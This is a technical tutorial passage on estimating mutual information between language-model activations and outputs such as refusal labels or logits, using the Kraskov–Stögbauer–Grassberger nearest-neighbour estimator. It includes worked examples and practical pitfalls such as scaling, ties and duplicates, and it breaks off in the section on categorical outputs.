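# Estimating Mutual Information Between a Model's Activations and Its Outputs from Nearest-Neighbour Distances

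## What mutual information between an activation and an output means

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Calculating it exactly requires the variables' joint probability distribution, which people working with real data almost never have, so they estimate mutual information from samples. The KSG estimator, which Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published in 2004, does this using the distances between neighbouring data points.

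While a language model processes a prompt, it computes long vectors of numbers called activations. Some of these numbers are related to what the model will write, such as which word comes next or whether it will refuse the request. Mutual information would measure how strongly they are related. Whether the KSG estimator can estimate this quantity is a harder question, and the answer depends first on what exactly the two variables are.

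### The two variables

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector called an activation, or hidden state, which might have 4,096 coordinates in a mid-sized model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) writes it as h with two indices, one for the layer and one for the position. Both are needed because a prompt of 100 tokens in a 32-layer model produces 3,200 activations, and anyone measuring mutual information has to choose which to use.

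The activation is a fixed list of numbers for any one prompt, but it becomes a random variable, X, when we draw the prompt at random from a collection.

The output, Y, can be chosen in more ways. It can be the next token, which is one category out of a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. It can be a logit, the raw score the network assigns to a token before it turns scores into probabilities. It can be a behaviour label. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) used a second language model to sort answers to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and compliance. To study the whole answer, one can pass it through a separate network that returns an embedding, a vector summarising the text's meaning. The output can also be a count, such as the number of tokens the model has left to write. *How Much is Left?* (2026) is about how well activations predict that number. The mathematics is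 different for categorical outputs, such as tokens and behaviour labels, and continuous ones, such as logits and embeddings.

### Entropy, and the reduction in it

Uncertainty about a categorical variable has a standard measure, entropy, which Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), defined as

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over the categories. The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base two gives bits and the natural logarithm gives nats, with one nat equal to about 1.443 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A behaviour that occurs in 10% of cases has 0.469 bit, and one that occurs in 1% of cases has 0.081 bit, since an observer who always bets against it is nearly always right.

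Knowing X changes the probabilities of Y. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, averaged over the values of X, and mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

For two categorical variables the same number comes out of a comparison between the joint probabilities and the ones that independence would produce:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

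This second form shows that mutual information is symmetric in X and Y. It is zero when X and Y are independent, because every ratio inside the logarithm is then one. The converse also holds, so zero mutual information rules out any kind of dependence.

For example, suppose a researcher reduces the activation to a yes-or-no fact, whether one coordinate is above some threshold, and records whether the model refused each of 1,000 prompts.

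| | Refused | Complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate high | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Coordinate low | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model refuses 10% of the time, so H(Y) is 0.469 bit. Among the prompts with a high coordinate, it refuses 40% of the time, so the entropy is 0.971 bit. Among the rest, it refuses 2.5% of the time, so the entropy is 0.169 bit. Weighting the two entropies by 0.2 and 0.8 gives H(Y|X) = 0.329 bit, and the mutual information is 0.469 − 0.329 = 0.140 bit, or 0.097 nat.

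In this table, seeing a high coordinate makes the observer less certain about the outcome, raising the entropy from 0.469 to 0.971 bit. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty, so a particular observation can still increase uncertainty. The coordinate also carries information about refusal that accuracy does not measure. The probability of refusal is 2.5% when the coordinate is low and 40% when it is high, but "complied" is the best single guess in both rows, so a classifier that uses the coordinate is right 90% of the time, the same as one that ignores it.

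### The ceiling that the base rate sets

When Y is a category, H(Y|X) cannot fall below zero, and it follows that

I(X;Y) ≤ H(Y).

The upper limit on mutual information does not depend on the size of the activation. A vector of 4,096 real numbers can carry at most 0.469 bit about a behaviour that occurs in 10% of cases, and at most 0.081 bit about one that occurs in 1%. Many safety-relevant behaviours are rare, so this limit is often low for them. The limit can also be used to check estimates, since an estimate of 0.3 bit about a 1% behaviour must be due to estimator error.

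The upper limit on the mutual information, H(Y), depends on how the outputs are labelled. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen reports 83.1% refusals, 10.9% partial answers and 5.9% compliance, which gives an entropy of about 0.81 bit. Counting partial answers as compliance lowers it to 0.66 bit, and counting them as refusals lowers it to 0.32 bit, even though the answers are the same. An estimate in bits is therefore hard to interpret without H(Y), and the share I(X;Y)/H(Y) is often easier to read. In the worked example it is about 30%.

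### Continuous variables and changes of coordinates

An activation has no categories to sum over. For a variable with a probability density p, the corresponding formula is the differential entropy,

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx,

and it behaves less well than the name suggests. Shannon pointed out that it depends on the coordinate system and can be negative. A variable spread evenly over an interval of length one half has a differential entropy of −1 bit, and measuring the same variable in units half as large brings it to zero.

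Differential entropy depends on scale, which is a practical problem for activations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared hidden states of several thousand dimensions in three models. The average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. That difference in scale adds 9 to 10 bits of differential entropy per coordinate and is unrelated to what either network computes.

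Mutual information escapes the problem because it is a difference. For continuous variables with a joint density,

I(X;Y) = h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y),

and a change of units adds the same amount to h(X) as to h(X,Y), so it drops out. If Y is a category and X is continuous, the earlier formula H(Y) − H(Y|X) still applies. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, prove the general fact in an appendix: replacing X by any smooth, uniquely invertible function of X, and doing likewise with Y, leaves the mutual information unchanged. Stretching, rotating or bending the activation space makes no difference so long as no two points merge.

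An invertible change of coordinates provably leaves the true mutual information unchanged, but it can change an estimate made from a finite sample. For example, multiplying one coordinate of an activation by 1,000 does not affect the mutual information, but it changes which points are near each other, and so changes an estimate based on distances. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, attribute much of the difficulty of estimating mutual information to this mismatch, because no estimator can behave correctly under every change of coordinates. They say this is why systematic error usually does more harm than random scatter, especially with continuous variables.

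### What processing can do

Changes of coordinates that merge points are another matter. The data processing inequality says that if T is computed from X alone, then

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Projecting an activation from 4,096 coordinates down to ten can lose information about the output but cannot add any, so the true mutual information after the projection is a lower bound on the true mutual information before it. Likewise, every activation at a prompt token is a function of the prompt, so none contains more information about the answer than the prompt's text does.

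Across all positions taken together, a later layer cannot carry more information about the output than an earlier one. The activation at a single position can, because attention brings in information from other tokens. The evidence in *How Much is Left?* is consistent with this. Probes (small predictors trained on activations) made large errors about the remaining answer length in the early layers, and the errors fell through the middle of the network and levelled off in the upper third. At the lowest layer, where the activation reflects only the current token, the probe did much worse than one reading all layers. Part of the improvement in later layers could still come from the network rearranging information into a form that a linear probe reads more easily, whereas the inequality concerns all the information present, whatever its form.

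### What to fix before measuring

*Information measures*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes mutual information as a function of the joint distribution of the two variables. For a language model, that distribution depends on the model, the set of prompts and the way answers are sampled, so the information that layer 14 carries about refusal, for example, is defined only when all three are specified.

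The mutual information depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the network. The network in the table refuses 40% of the time when the coordinate is high and 2.5% when it is low. If the coordinate is high in half of the prompts instead of a fifth, the mutual information rises from 0.140 to 0.176 bit, even though the network is unchanged. If the coordinate is high in every prompt, the mutual information drops to zero, because a constant carries no information. A benchmark made up entirely of flagrantly harmful requests can therefore produce a low figure, and so can one made up entirely of harmless requests.

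Sampling temperature has an effect of similar size. The software divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and half the prompts favour the first by two logits while the other half favour the second by the same margin. At temperature 1 the favoured token appears 88% of the time and the activation carries 0.47 bit about the choice. At temperature 0.3 it appears 99.9% of the time and the activation carries 0.99 bit, although the activations have not changed.

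Larsen's measurements show how much the sampling matters for behaviour labels in practice. He put 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. With Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between repetitions for 5.1% of the prompts at temperature 0 and for 23.6% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the choice of token ought to be fixed, and Larsen attributes the remaining variation to rounding differences on the graphics processors and to inconsistency in the model that assigns the labels. Two such judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both had labelled. Random mislabelling amounts to further processing of the output, so it can only lower the mutual information. (When the activation does determine the output, other difficulties arise, which a later section covers.)

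The choice of layer also matters. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines refusal in a multilingual model and finds that harmful and harmless prompts are most distinct at layer 9, where the gap between the two groups is 0.95 standard deviations. The change in the activation that accompanies refusal keeps growing well past layer 9, rising from a magnitude of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Magnitude doesn't measure mutual information, but the pattern suggests that "the prompt is harmful" and "the model will refuse" are different outputs, and that the best layer for one may be a poor choice for the other. Measuring every layer and reporting the highest estimate doesn't solve this, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer slightly below the middle of each network in advance, then checked it against a sweep of ten depths.

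Activations are usually taken at the last token. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the assumption that the full stop at the end of "Boston is in the US." holds everything the model has computed about the sentence's truth, and concludes that the relevant position is not known beforehand. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that drift and repetition often corrupt the last position in generated text, and uses the last token of the first generated sentence instead. An activation taken after the model has begun to answer also depends on the opening of that answer, so high mutual information with "refused" may reflect little more than the words "I can't help". Measuring what the model's activations contain about its behaviour in advance requires a position in the prompt.

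A statement of mutual information is usable only if it specifies the prompts, the layer, the token position and the definition of the output, including the temperature and the labelling procedure.

### Detecting dependence and measuring it

Someone might estimate mutual information to find out whether X and Y depend on each other at all, meaning whether I(X;Y) is above zero, or to find out how large I(X;Y) is.

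Detecting a dependence is easier than measuring it. An estimator that always overestimates by 0.3 bit can still detect a dependence, provided that the error is the same on data where the dependence has been deliberately broken, because the comparison cancels the error. But the same error would make a measurement badly misleading. In the worked example, it would turn 0.140 bit into 0.440, close to the ceiling of 0.469, and a weak relationship would look almost complete. With enough prompts, a researcher can also detect a dependence of a thousandth of a bit that has no practical importance. Neither detection nor measurement establishes that the network uses the information, since an activation can carry information about an output without causing it.

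### Why correlation and counting fall short

Correlation is the simplest way to look for dependence, and it is sufficient when two variables are jointly Gaussian. Their mutual information is then −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 0.83 nat, or 1.20 bits. In other cases, correlation can miss dependence entirely. If a model refuses whenever some coordinate is far from zero in either direction, and the coordinate is as often positive as negative, its correlation with refusal is zero even though it determines the outcome. Checking coordinates one at a time can also miss dependence. In the standard example, given in the MIT notes, Y is 1 when two independent fair bits differ. Neither bit alone carries any information about Y, but together they carry one bit. A network could spread information over its coordinates in the same way.

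The direct alternative is to apply the formula after cutting each coordinate into intervals, counting the samples in each cell, and using the frequencies as probabilities. Kraskov and colleagues describe this binning as the most widespread approach of their time. It was also the early practice with neural networks. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) cut the output of every neuron into 30 equal intervals. Binning is reasonable in one or two dimensions, but the number of cells multiplies with every coordinate. Ten neurons with 30 intervals each give about 6 × 10¹⁴ cells, and an activation of 4,096 coordinates with only two intervals each gives about 10¹²³³.

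With that many cells, each sample has its own cell, and so each cell holds only one label. The estimated H(Y|X) is therefore zero, and the estimated mutual information equals the entropy of the labels, the largest value possible. Shuffling the labels at random would not change the result. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) explains that once the cells are larger than the gaps between clusters of activations, most points land in one cell and the estimate drops towards zero. The choice of cell size can produce nearly any estimate between zero and the entropy of the labels. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that for common kinds of deterministic network, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is either infinite or constant, so the rises and falls during training that earlier work had plotted using cells must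 have been estimation error.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, studied networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, so there are no intervals to choose and conditions are the most favourable for counting. On simulated data with 1,000 samples, the estimated entropy fell below the true entropy from seven or eight coordinates onward, and it levelled off near log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits, however high the true entropy was. They estimate that 10,000 samples are enough for a layer of about ten neurons. Ordinary activations have several hundred times as many coordinates, and each coordinate takes far more than two values.

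Kraskov and colleagues set the scale from the data instead of using an arbitrary grid. They measure the distance from each sample to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small whole number. This distance is shorter where samples are dense, which gives finer resolution, and longer where they are sparse, so no neighbourhood is ever empty. The number of dimensions still limits the method. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the combined number of coordinates in X and Y, and that older methods, including nearest-neighbour ones, often break down at around ten combined coordinates.

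## Computing the estimate from nearest-neighbour distances

The KSG estimator builds on a 1987 method by L. F. Kozachenko and N. N. Leonenko, which estimates the differential entropy of a single variable from the distance between each sample and its k-th nearest neighbour. Mutual information is h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y), so it can be computed from three such estimates, but their errors do not cancel. Kraskov and colleagues found a way to make the errors mostly cancel, and their final formula contains counts of points rather than distances.

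### From distances to entropy

Differential entropy is the average of −log p(x), so we can estimate it by estimating log p at each sample, averaging the results and changing the sign. Density is probability per unit of volume, so we can estimate it at a sample by taking the ball around the sample that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour and dividing the probability mass P inside the ball by the ball's volume.

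The mass P depends on the unknown distribution, but the average of its logarithm does not. Of the other N − 1 samples, k − 1 lie inside the ball, one lies on its surface and N − k − 1 lie outside. That arrangement gives P a probability density proportional to

Pᵏ⁻¹ (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻¹,

which Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, identify as a beta distribution. The average logarithm of a variable with this distribution is

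E[log P] = ψ(k) − ψ(N).

The digamma function ψ starts at ψ(1) = −0.577, increases by 1/n from n to n + 1, and is close to log n − 1/(2n) for large n. We can check the formula with two samples and k = 1. The ball centred on one sample that just reaches the other has a probability mass P uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average of log P is −1. The formula gives the same value, ψ(1) − ψ(2) = −1.

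Using k/N for the mass would introduce a bias. With 1,000 samples and k = 1, the logarithm of k/N is −6.91, whereas the true average of log P is −7.48. The gap of 0.58 nat shrinks to 0.13 at k = 4 and to 0.02 at k = 20. The correction matters because k is usually small in practice.

The next step is an approximation. Suppose the density is constant throughout the ball. Under the maximum norm the ball is a cube whose side ε is twice the distance to the k-th neighbour, so in d dimensions its volume is εᵈ and P ≈ p(x) εᵈ. Taking logarithms and averaging over the samples gives the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator:

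h(X) ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(k) + d · mean(log ε).

For other norms, the formula includes an added constant for the volume of the norm's ball. Widely spaced samples give a high entropy, and doubling all the distances adds d log 2, as it should for differential entropy. Treating the density as constant is the only approximation in the derivation, so the estimator would be unbiased if the density were constant. In simulations with Gaussians and sharp-edged uniform distributions, Kraskov and colleagues found that the error is roughly proportional to k/N, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor.

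### One radius for all three entropies

Applying this formula separately to X, to Y and to the pairs with the same k uses neighbourhoods of very different sizes. For example, if 10,000 points are spread evenly over a unit square, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.005 away in the square, but only about 0.00005 away along the x axis alone. The error in each entropy comes from variation in the density within the neighbourhood, so neighbourhoods of different sizes produce different errors, which do not fully cancel when one entropy is subtracted from another.

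The Kozachenko–Leonenko formula works for any k, and k can differ from sample to sample. Kraskov and colleagues use this freedom to keep the radius the same in all three spaces. For each sample:

1. Measure the distance to every other sample in the joint space, taking the larger of the distance between the two activations and the distance between the two outputs.
2. Take the distance to the k-th nearest sample as the radius.
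3. Count the other samples whose activations lie strictly closer than the radius, whatever their outputs. Call this nx.
4. Count the other samples whose outputs lie strictly closer than the radius, whatever their activations. Call this ny.

Suppose the k-th neighbour is farther away in activation than in output. The radius is then exactly the distance between the two activations. Since nx activations lie strictly closer, the k-th neighbour in the joint space is the (nx + 1)-th neighbour in the activation space, and the entropy formula applies there with nx + 1 in place of k. For the outputs the same substitution is only approximately right, but it improves as ny grows. If X has m coordinates and Y has q, the three entropies are

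h(X) ≈ ψ(N) − mean ψ(nx + 1) + m · mean(log ε)

h(Y) ≈ ψ(N) − mean ψ(ny + 1) + q · mean(log ε)

h(X,Y) ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(k) + (m + q) · mean(log ε).

Adding the first two and subtracting the third removes every term in ε, leaving

I₁ = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − mean[ψ(nx + 1) + ψ(ny + 1)].

(Anyone following the derivation in the 2004 paper should know that two of its intermediate entropy formulas have their signs reversed. The formula for I₁ is correct.)

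The distances within the activation space and within the output space can each use any norm. The joint distance must be the maximum of the two, because the volume of the joint neighbourhood is then the product of the volumes in X and Y, which is not true of a Euclidean ball in the joint space.

Since ψ is close to the logarithm, each sample contributes roughly log[kN/(nx · ny)], the log of the ratio between the number of joint neighbours and the number expected if activations and outputs were independent. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, 50 have activations within the radius and 60 have outputs within it. Under independence, about 50 × 60 / 1,000 = 3 prompts would meet both conditions. With k = 3, the actual number is also 3, so the sample contributes about zero. If only ten prompts met each condition, the expected number would be 0.1, and finding three would give a ratio of 30 and a contribution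 of about 3.4 nats, or 3.1 using ψ instead of the logarithm.

Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, measured how well the errors cancel by correlating the error in the joint entropy with the error in the entropy of X at each sample. For 1,024 pairs of independent uniform variables, the correlation rose from 0.13 when they estimated the entropies separately to 0.93 with KSG. For independent Gaussians, it rose from 0.46 to 0.68. They propose this as the main reason KSG is more accurate, but only as a hypothesis, because their theoretical bounds on the error shrink at the same rate for both methods.

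### The second version

I₁ uses the entropy formula exactly in only one of the two marginal spaces. In the other, the radius falls between the distances to two successive neighbours, and Gao and colleagues show that this causes a bias of order 1/nx or 1/ny. This bias shrinks as the counts nx and ny grow, but the counts stay small when the two variables are strongly dependent.

To reduce this problem, Kraskov and colleagues replace the square neighbourhood with a rectangle. Among the k nearest neighbours in the joint space, the largest distance in activation sets the half-width, and the largest distance in output sets the half-height. The average logarithm of the rectangle's mass is ψ(k) − 1/k − ψ(N). This time nx counts the activations at a distance less than or equal to the half-width, ny does the same for outputs and the half-height, and the estimate is

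I₂ = ψ(k) − 1/k + ψ(N) − mean[ψ(nx) + ψ(ny)].

This derivation also has a gap. The parts of the square outside the rectangle cannot contain any samples, because a sample there would have changed the set of k nearest neighbours. Kraskov and colleagues account for this in the joint entropy but not in the two marginal entropies. They expect the resulting error to vanish as the number of samples grows, but concede that "any justification ultimately relies on numerics".

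For the same k, I₁ has slightly less random scatter, because its counts tend to be larger, and I₂ has less bias. "Estimating Mutual Information" (2004) considers either suitable for most purposes but prefers I₂ in very high dimensions, where the square used by I₁ tends to be much larger than necessary in most directions. In two dimensions, switching between them has nearly the same effect as a small change in k. The average of I₁ depends mainly on k/N and that of I₂ on (k − ½)/N, so the average of I₂ with k = 3 falls between those of I₁ with k = 2 and k = 3.

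### Five pairs by hand

Take k = 1 and the five (x, y) pairs (0, 0), (1, 1.2), (2.1, 1.9), (3.3, 3.5) and (4.6, 4.4), where x could be one coordinate of an activation and y a logit. The nearest neighbour of the first pair is (1, 1.2), which is 1 away in x and 1.2 away in y, so the radius is the larger distance, 1.2. One other x value is strictly closer than 1.2 to 0, so nx is 1. The closest other y value is exactly 1.2 away, so ny is 0. The same steps give nx and ny for the other pairs.

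| Pair | Nearest neighbour | Radius | nx | ny | ψ(nx + 1) + ψ(ny + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1.2) | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.154 |
| (1, 1.2) | (2.1, 1.9) | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.846 |
| (2.1, 1.9) | (1, 1.2) | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.154 |
| (3.3, 3.5) | (4.6, 4.4) | 1.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.846 |
| (4.6, 4.4) | (3.3, 3.5) | 1.3 | 0 | 1 | −0.154 |

The last column uses ψ(1) = −0.577 and ψ(2) = 0.423, and its mean is 0.246. With ψ(5) = 1.506, the estimate is

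I₁ = −0.577 + 1.506 − 0.246 = 0.683 nat,

or 0.986 bit. The exact value is 41/60 nat, because the digamma function's constant cancels.

I₂ gives the same 0.683 nat for these pairs. Estimating the three entropies separately with k = 1 gives 2.88 + 2.63 − 3.83 = 1.68 nats, about 1 nat more. The pairs have a correlation of 0.994, and a Gaussian distribution with that correlation has 2.2 nats of mutual information, which is more than I₁ can return from five samples (a later section derives the maximum). Five samples are far too few for a meaningful estimate, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

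### Accuracy on Gaussian data

Kraskov and colleagues mainly tested the estimator on pairs of Gaussian variables, whose exact mutual information follows from their correlation. They used correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and averaged over more than two million simulated datasets at sample sizes up to 1,000 and about 100,000 datasets at 40,000 samples. The average estimate approached the exact value in every case. At a correlation of 0.9, where the exact value is 0.830 nat, the bias with k = 3 shrank with sample size N roughly as N^(−0.5) near 1,000 samples and as N^(−0.85) at the largest sizes. They suspect the bias eventually shrinks as 1/N.

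Gao and colleagues give figures for the same correlation of 0.9, with k = 1:

| Number of samples | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of three separate estimates (nats) | 0.059 | 0.103 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Bias of KSG (nats) | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

KSG is closer to the exact value at every sample size, and its bias is about 3% of that value even with 100 samples. The figures fall unevenly, probably because some random scatter remains in the averages.

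Variation between samples is a bigger problem at these sizes. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, drew 20 sets of 200 samples from a Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.6. With k = 1, the estimates averaged 0.32 bit, the correct value, but their standard deviation was 0.12 bit. In the 2004 simulations, the standard deviation shrank as one over the square root of N, so reducing it to 0.012 bit would take about 20,000 samples.

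Kraskov and colleagues also estimated the information between a vector and a single number, as one would for an activation and a logit. They used 50,000 samples of Gaussian variables with every pairwise correlation equal to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The average estimates agreed well with theory in every dimension they tried, while an earlier method was inaccurate from six dimensions upward. The standard deviation grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. Gaussian variables are an easy test because their density is smooth and has only one peak, which may not be true of activations.

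### Choosing k

A small k usually lowers the bias, because the density is closer to constant within a small neighbourhood. It also increases the scatter, because the counts nx and ny are then small and vary a lot from sample to sample. A large k reduces the scatter but averages over fine structure in the density, so the estimate of mutual information is usually too low. Kraskov and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4 for measuring mutual information, and a much larger k, up to about half the number of samples, for testing whether two variables are independent.

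The average of I₁ depends mainly on k/N, so an estimate from 2,000 samples with k = 4 has about the same bias as one from 1,000 samples with k = 2, and less scatter. A researcher who collects more data can therefore raise k somewhat. Holmes and Nemenman expect the best k to grow more slowly than N, so that the neighbourhoods shrink while the counts grow, but they think typical experimental datasets are too small for such scaling rules to help.

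They choose k by experiment instead. They divide the data at random into two non-overlapping parts, then three, up to about ten, estimate the mutual information in each part, and check whether the average changes with the size of the parts. If it changes by more than the scatter can explain, the estimate is biased. With 400 Gaussian samples and a true value of 0.322 bit, k = 20 gave estimates that were clearly too low, k = 1 gave estimates that varied so much that some were negative, and k = 4 gave little bias and little scatter. They keep the values of k that show no significant drift over the widest range of sample sizes, ideally a tenfold range, and choose the one with the least scatter. They warn against extrapolating the drift to an infinite sample, because nobody knows the mathematical form of the bias. For some datasets no k meets this criterion, and they advise reducing the number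 of dimensions or accepting that the estimator can't give a reliable answer.

The choice of k may also depend on the dimension. The documentation of driada, a Python package, suggests k = 5 for up to three dimensions in total, 10 for four to six, and 20 beyond that. These values appear next to a warning that a corrected variant of KSG becomes unstable unless k exceeds the dimension, so they may not apply to the ordinary estimator.

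### Scaling the coordinates

The joint distance is the larger of the distance in activation and the distance in output, so the units of each variable affect the estimate. Multiplying every y value in the five pairs by 1,000 makes the nearest neighbour depend on y alone. Every radius is then at least 700, so nx is 4 for every pair, while ny is always 0. The estimate becomes ψ(1) + ψ(5) − ψ(5) − ψ(1) = 0, so the estimator no longer detects any dependence.

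Kraskov and colleagues suggest first rescaling both variables to unit variance. For an activation, a researcher can rescale the whole vector by one factor or each coordinate by its own. With a single factor, the coordinates with the largest variance still dominate the distances. Separate factors give every coordinate equal influence, including those unrelated to the output, and in a vector of several thousand coordinates these could easily outweigh the rest. Mutual information is the same under either rescaling, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one.

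Rescaling doesn't fix a skewed distribution. In one of the 2004 tests, where points were sharply concentrated near the axes, the estimator failed on the raw values but gave excellent results on the logarithms of both variables. On another skewed distribution, taking logarithms helped but the estimates remained too low. Holmes and Nemenman use a more general transformation. They rank the values of each coordinate and replace each with the value a standard normal variable would have at that rank. On 10,000 samples from a log-normal distribution with a true mutual information of 0.322 bit, the estimates from the raw data were far too low for every k they tried, and in some runs adding data made them worse and even negative. After the transformation, the estimates agreed with the true value for every k tested. Holmes and Nemenman acknowledge that this example is favourable because the transformation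 makes the two variables jointly Gaussian, which would not generally happen. The transformation also gave good results with three coordinates on each side and on two biological datasets, although the true value for the biological data is unknown.

### Ties and duplicates

The derivation assumes continuous variables, for which exact ties have zero probability, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so ties do occur. Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, and one common format keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so many prompts can share the same logit. Kraskov and colleagues warn that ties lead to wrong results in any method that counts nearest neighbours, and recommend breaking them with very small random noise, around 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ changes nothing.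 Activations therefore need to be converted to double precision before the noise is added.

Adding noise does not solve the problem of duplicate records. Suppose a prompt appears twice among 1,000 samples, with the same activation and the same logit. With k = 1, each copy has a radius of zero and both its counts are zero, so it contributes ψ(1,000) + 0.577 = 7.48 nats to the average. With a little noise, the other copy is still by far the nearest neighbour, and the contribution only falls to 6.48 nats. A dataset with many repeated prompts can therefore appear to show strong dependence where there is none.

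Holmes and Nemenman show the size of this effect with the bootstrap, a standard way to calculate error bars that resamples the data with replacement and so creates duplicates. For 200 Gaussian samples with a true mutual information of 0.32 bits, the bootstrapped estimates averaged 1.32 bits, about four times the true value, and their standard deviation was nearly double the correct one. Removing duplicate prompts is a simple precaution. Collecting several answers to each prompt, as Larsen did to measure refusals, causes a related problem, because the same activation appears several times and the samples are no longer independent.

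### Strict counts

I₁ counts the points strictly inside the radius and then adds one. If a program also includes points exactly on the edge and still adds one, it counts the k-th neighbour twice in one of the two spaces. For the five pairs, this mistake changes the estimate from 0.683 to −0.117 nat. The mistake matters less with larger counts. At a count of 50, the extra point lowers a sample's contribution by about 0.02 nat.

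Published formulas differ on this point. Gao and colleagues analyse a version that includes points on the edge, still adds one, and uses log N instead of ψ(N). These differences disappear as N grows, so they don't affect theorems about large samples, but on the five pairs that formula gives −0.013 nat. Mesner and Shalizi also include points on the edge, because their estimator must handle data with genuine ties, and they compensate by not adding one.

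The code in scikit-learn's *_mutual_info.py* applies the strict rule indirectly. It replaces each radius with the next smaller number the computer can represent, counts every sample up to and including that distance, and subtracts one because the search also finds the sample itself. A programmer can check a new implementation on the five pairs, since any mistake of this kind shifts the result well away from 0.683.

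### Negative estimates

An estimate of mutual information can be negative, even though the true value never is. If the true value is zero, an unbiased estimator must sometimes give negative estimates. Holmes and Nemenman accept a negative estimate when zero lies within its error bars, but treat consistently and significantly negative estimates as evidence that the estimator has failed.

scikit-learn replaces negative estimates with zero. This is harmless for a single number that someone only wants to read, but it creates a bias when a researcher averages many estimates. If the true value is zero at all 32 layers of a network and half the estimates fall below zero, setting those to zero leaves a positive average and suggests that the layers carry information. It also hides the large negative values that would reveal a failure. Anyone planning to average or compare estimates should keep the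 negative values.

### Software settings and computing cost

The default settings vary between packages. scikit-learn uses k = 3, rescales each continuous variable to unit variance, adds noise of relative size 10⁻¹⁰ and reports nats. IDTxl uses k = 4, adds noise of 10⁻⁸ and does not standardise the data. infomeasure, as described in *Kraskov-Stoegbauer-Grassberger (KSG) MI Estimation*, adds noise of 10⁻¹⁰, does not rescale the data and reports nats. infovar uses k = 3 and reports bits. The same activations can therefore give different estimates in different packages, and a published estimate is hard to reproduce without the version of the estimator, k, the scaling, the noise and the unit. infovar's code derives from NPEET, whose page, *Non-parametric Entropy Estimation Toolbox*, warns that these estimators do poorly when the variables are strongly related. A later section covers this problem.

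An easier mistake with activations is to use scikit-learn's function for continuous outputs to estimate the information in the whole vector. Given a matrix of activations with 4,096 columns, the function returns 4,096 estimates, one for each coordinate. Adding them up does not give the information in the whole vector, because information shared by two identical coordinates would be counted twice, and information carried only by two coordinates in combination, like the pair of fair bits in the earlier example, would not be counted at all. Estimating the information in the whole activation requires software that accepts vectors.

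Computing time is rarely an obstacle. The simplest program compares every pair of samples, so its running time grows with the square of N. "Estimating Mutual Information" (2004) considers this acceptable only up to about 300 samples, and for larger datasets it sorts the points or places them on grids, which works well in two dimensions. These shortcuts lose most of their advantage in high dimensions, but modern hardware makes them less necessary. Comparing 10,000 activations of 4,096 coordinates involves about 50 million pairs and 2 × 10¹¹ subtractions, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. The distances between activations can be stored and reused for every value of k and every choice of output.

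## Estimating when the output is a category

Most behaviours are labels, such as refused or complied. The KSG derivation does not cover labels because Kraskov and colleagues assume that each variable has a probability density, and a label takes only a few values. Estimating the three entropies separately fails because many prompts share each label, so the distance to the k-th nearest label is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) shows that the estimate of mutual information is then minus infinity too. KSG returns a finite number, but that number may not be meaningful.

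### Labels coded as numbers

Suppose a researcher records one activation coordinate for eight prompts. The model complied when the coordinate was 1.0, 1.4, 2.1, 2.9 and 4.7, and refused when it was 4.0, 5.2 and 5.9. To use KSG, the researcher codes "complied" as 0 and "refused" as some other number. The choice of number has no effect on the true mutual information, but with k = 1 it changes the estimate:

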